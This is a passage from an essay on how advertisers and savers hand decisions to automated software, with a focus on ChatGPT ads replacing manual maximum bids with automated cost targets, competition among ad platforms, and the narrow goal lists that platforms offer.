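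People's beliefs about competition can also change what they do. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy, such as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. An owner who believes that every rival has automated may automate too, much as Owen accepted some of Meta's suggestions because she feared a penalty. The next owner then has more reason to believe that every rival has automated.

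### Platforms compete for advertisers too

Competition among platforms can lead them to automate even if advertisers feel no pressure from their own rivals. Advertising in ChatGPT is a useful case because OpenAI had no advertisers to retain when it began a US pilot in February 2026. By the end of August, it had tens of thousands of advertisers and an annual revenue rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That revenue rate is less than half a percent of Meta's.

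In May, OpenAI opened its advertising service to all US businesses. Advertisers had to name a price, and OpenAI recommended starting with a maximum of $3 to $5 per click. In August, it added a strategy called Maximize results, which sets the bids and tries to get as many clicks or sales as possible from the budget.

PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups* (2026) reports that an advertiser who prefers to set her own maximum bid has to select that option again for each eligible new ad group. The automated strategy doesn't guarantee a particular cost per sale. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* directed advertisers who needed a firm bid limit to the manual option.

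OpenAI is now removing the option to set a maximum bid. In November, it began offering targets for the average cost per sale or click, and existing campaigns will lose their maximum bids on January 1, 2027, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Is Replacing Max Bid & Max CPC With Cost Targets*. That will be less than eight months after OpenAI required advertisers to set a price manually.

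OpenAI has only a tiny part of the advertising market, so market dominance can't explain this. Anyone who wants to advertise in ChatGPT has to accept OpenAI's terms, because OpenAI controls all the ad space there, but most of its advertisers can presumably leave without losing much.

OpenAI has a more ordinary reason to automate: it wants to attract small businesses that have never set a bid. It offers new advertisers $500 in credit when they spend $500, and a member of its product team said building a campaign could take under 60 seconds, according to Marketing Brew's *OpenAI looks to streamline ChatGPT ad campaign creation with redesigned onboarding experience*.

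OpenAI has also copied features that advertisers know from other platforms. The analyst Debra Aho Williamson, quoted in Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.*, described click bidding and sales tracking as "basic building blocks" that advertisers need before they feel comfortable testing ChatGPT.

A change to OpenAI's ad auction may also make manual bidding less attractive. On November 5, an OpenAI help page still described a second-price auction, adjusted for relevance. Search Engine Journal noticed that a later version said the winning bid sets the price. If winners now pay what they bid, software with data from many auctions can judge better than a business owner how low to bid. The platform's rules would then create some of the need for automation, as with Google's looser keyword matching.

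Combining channels is also a way for Google to compete. Robert Webster of TAU Marketing Solutions told Digiday that Google uses its own measurement to "prove it works better" than other channels. He expects this to draw money away from independent buying software and from publishers that sell their ad space directly.

But competition between platforms can also give some control back to advertisers. Google tested checkboxes that let advertisers opt out of Search Partners and the Display Network, possibly in response to ChatGPT. PPC Land reports that TikTok added ways to override its Smart+ automation in early 2026, after advertisers complained about gaps in control. In June, Google restored target CPA and target ROAS as separate bidding strategies, which it had earlier folded into others.

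Together with Google's channel reports, these concessions support Jedlička's objection that people push back. They also show the limits of pushing back, since advertisers waited years for the channel reports. Advertisers mostly won better ways to inspect and restrict the software, not a return to manual work. In October, Microsoft reduced advertisers' control when it stopped offering a maximum price per click on some new automated campaigns because the limit could interfere with its bidding system.

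### Savers delegated without a race

If the saver's neighbour moves $10,000 from two risky stocks into a robo-advisor's portfolio, the saver's return barely changes, so she doesn't have to do the same to protect her savings. The second premise of the argument from competition is therefore false for robo-advice, yet millions of people delegated.

Lower cost, saved time and easier access explain much of this delegation, as suggested by the smaller savers who joined Wealthfront after it cut its account minimum. Advertising also brought in some of the German bank's clients, and Vanguard and Schwab started their services with money from existing clients.

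The providers compete with one another. Competition on advertised fees may have encouraged Schwab to charge no advisory fee and earn its income less visibly, from its clients' cash.

The trading agents at Robinhood and Public could start something more like a race. Before costs, all investors together earn the market's return, so one trader can beat the market only if others fall behind it. A customer who trades by hand against faster agents could end up with the trades the agents rejected, much as the boot shop ended up with the worthless clicks. She can avoid this by buying an index fund instead of trading. The boot shop has no such option, because nobody sells an average share of all the clicks in the market.

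### Whether the goals moved as well

Advertisers and savers still choose their goals, but mostly from lists that someone else wrote. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers there can choose views, clicks or conversions, and a conversion must be one of the standard events the company supports. Google and Meta offer similar lists. None of the three lets the boot shop simply ask for the most profit after returns.

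The owner has to express the goal through a proxy, such as a conversion value for each order. The proxy may be poor, as it was for Playrix when Meta offered no goal longer than seven days. Providers also suggest part of the goal, as Google does with recommended budgets and new-customer values and Wealthfront does with cautious risk scores. Users can choose something else, but many will accept the suggestions.

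Zoheb Hajiyani, who works on OpenAI's advertising product, described an agent that a restaurant owner could instruct in one sentence, saying that she has $500 a month and wants to pay no more than $5 per reservation. But the target that OpenAI introduced in November is only an average to aim for, so it would not enforce her $5 limit.

The change also affects instructions that advertisers have already written. Since November 18, OpenAI has treated the number in its old maximum-bid field as an average target when outside software creates a campaign. Suppose five clicks are available at $1, $2, $3, $5 and $9. With a maximum of $4, the boot shop buys the first three for $6. With the same $4 as an average target, it can buy all five for $20, including the two that cost more than $4.

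Competition between advertisers can also change the goals they set. Suppose the boot shop and its rival each bid the most they can pay for a click and still meet their ROAS target. For a click worth $6, a target of 3 gives a bid of $2. If the rival lowers its target to 2, its bid rises to $3 and it wins the click. The boot shop's owner then has to accept a lower return or fewer sales. But this pressure is much older than automation, since a rival bidding by hand could also accept a smaller profit.

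Advertisers have given up most of the execution and some of the power to define the goal. They still decide what they want, but only within the goals the platform's software accepts, and the platform also decides whether their limits are binding. Rivalry between advertisers may help explain why they handed over bidding, but it doesn't explain well why they have so few goals to choose from. A shop that could give its software a more accurate account of its profits would have an advantage over its rivals, so competition should make advertisers demand better ways to state their goals.
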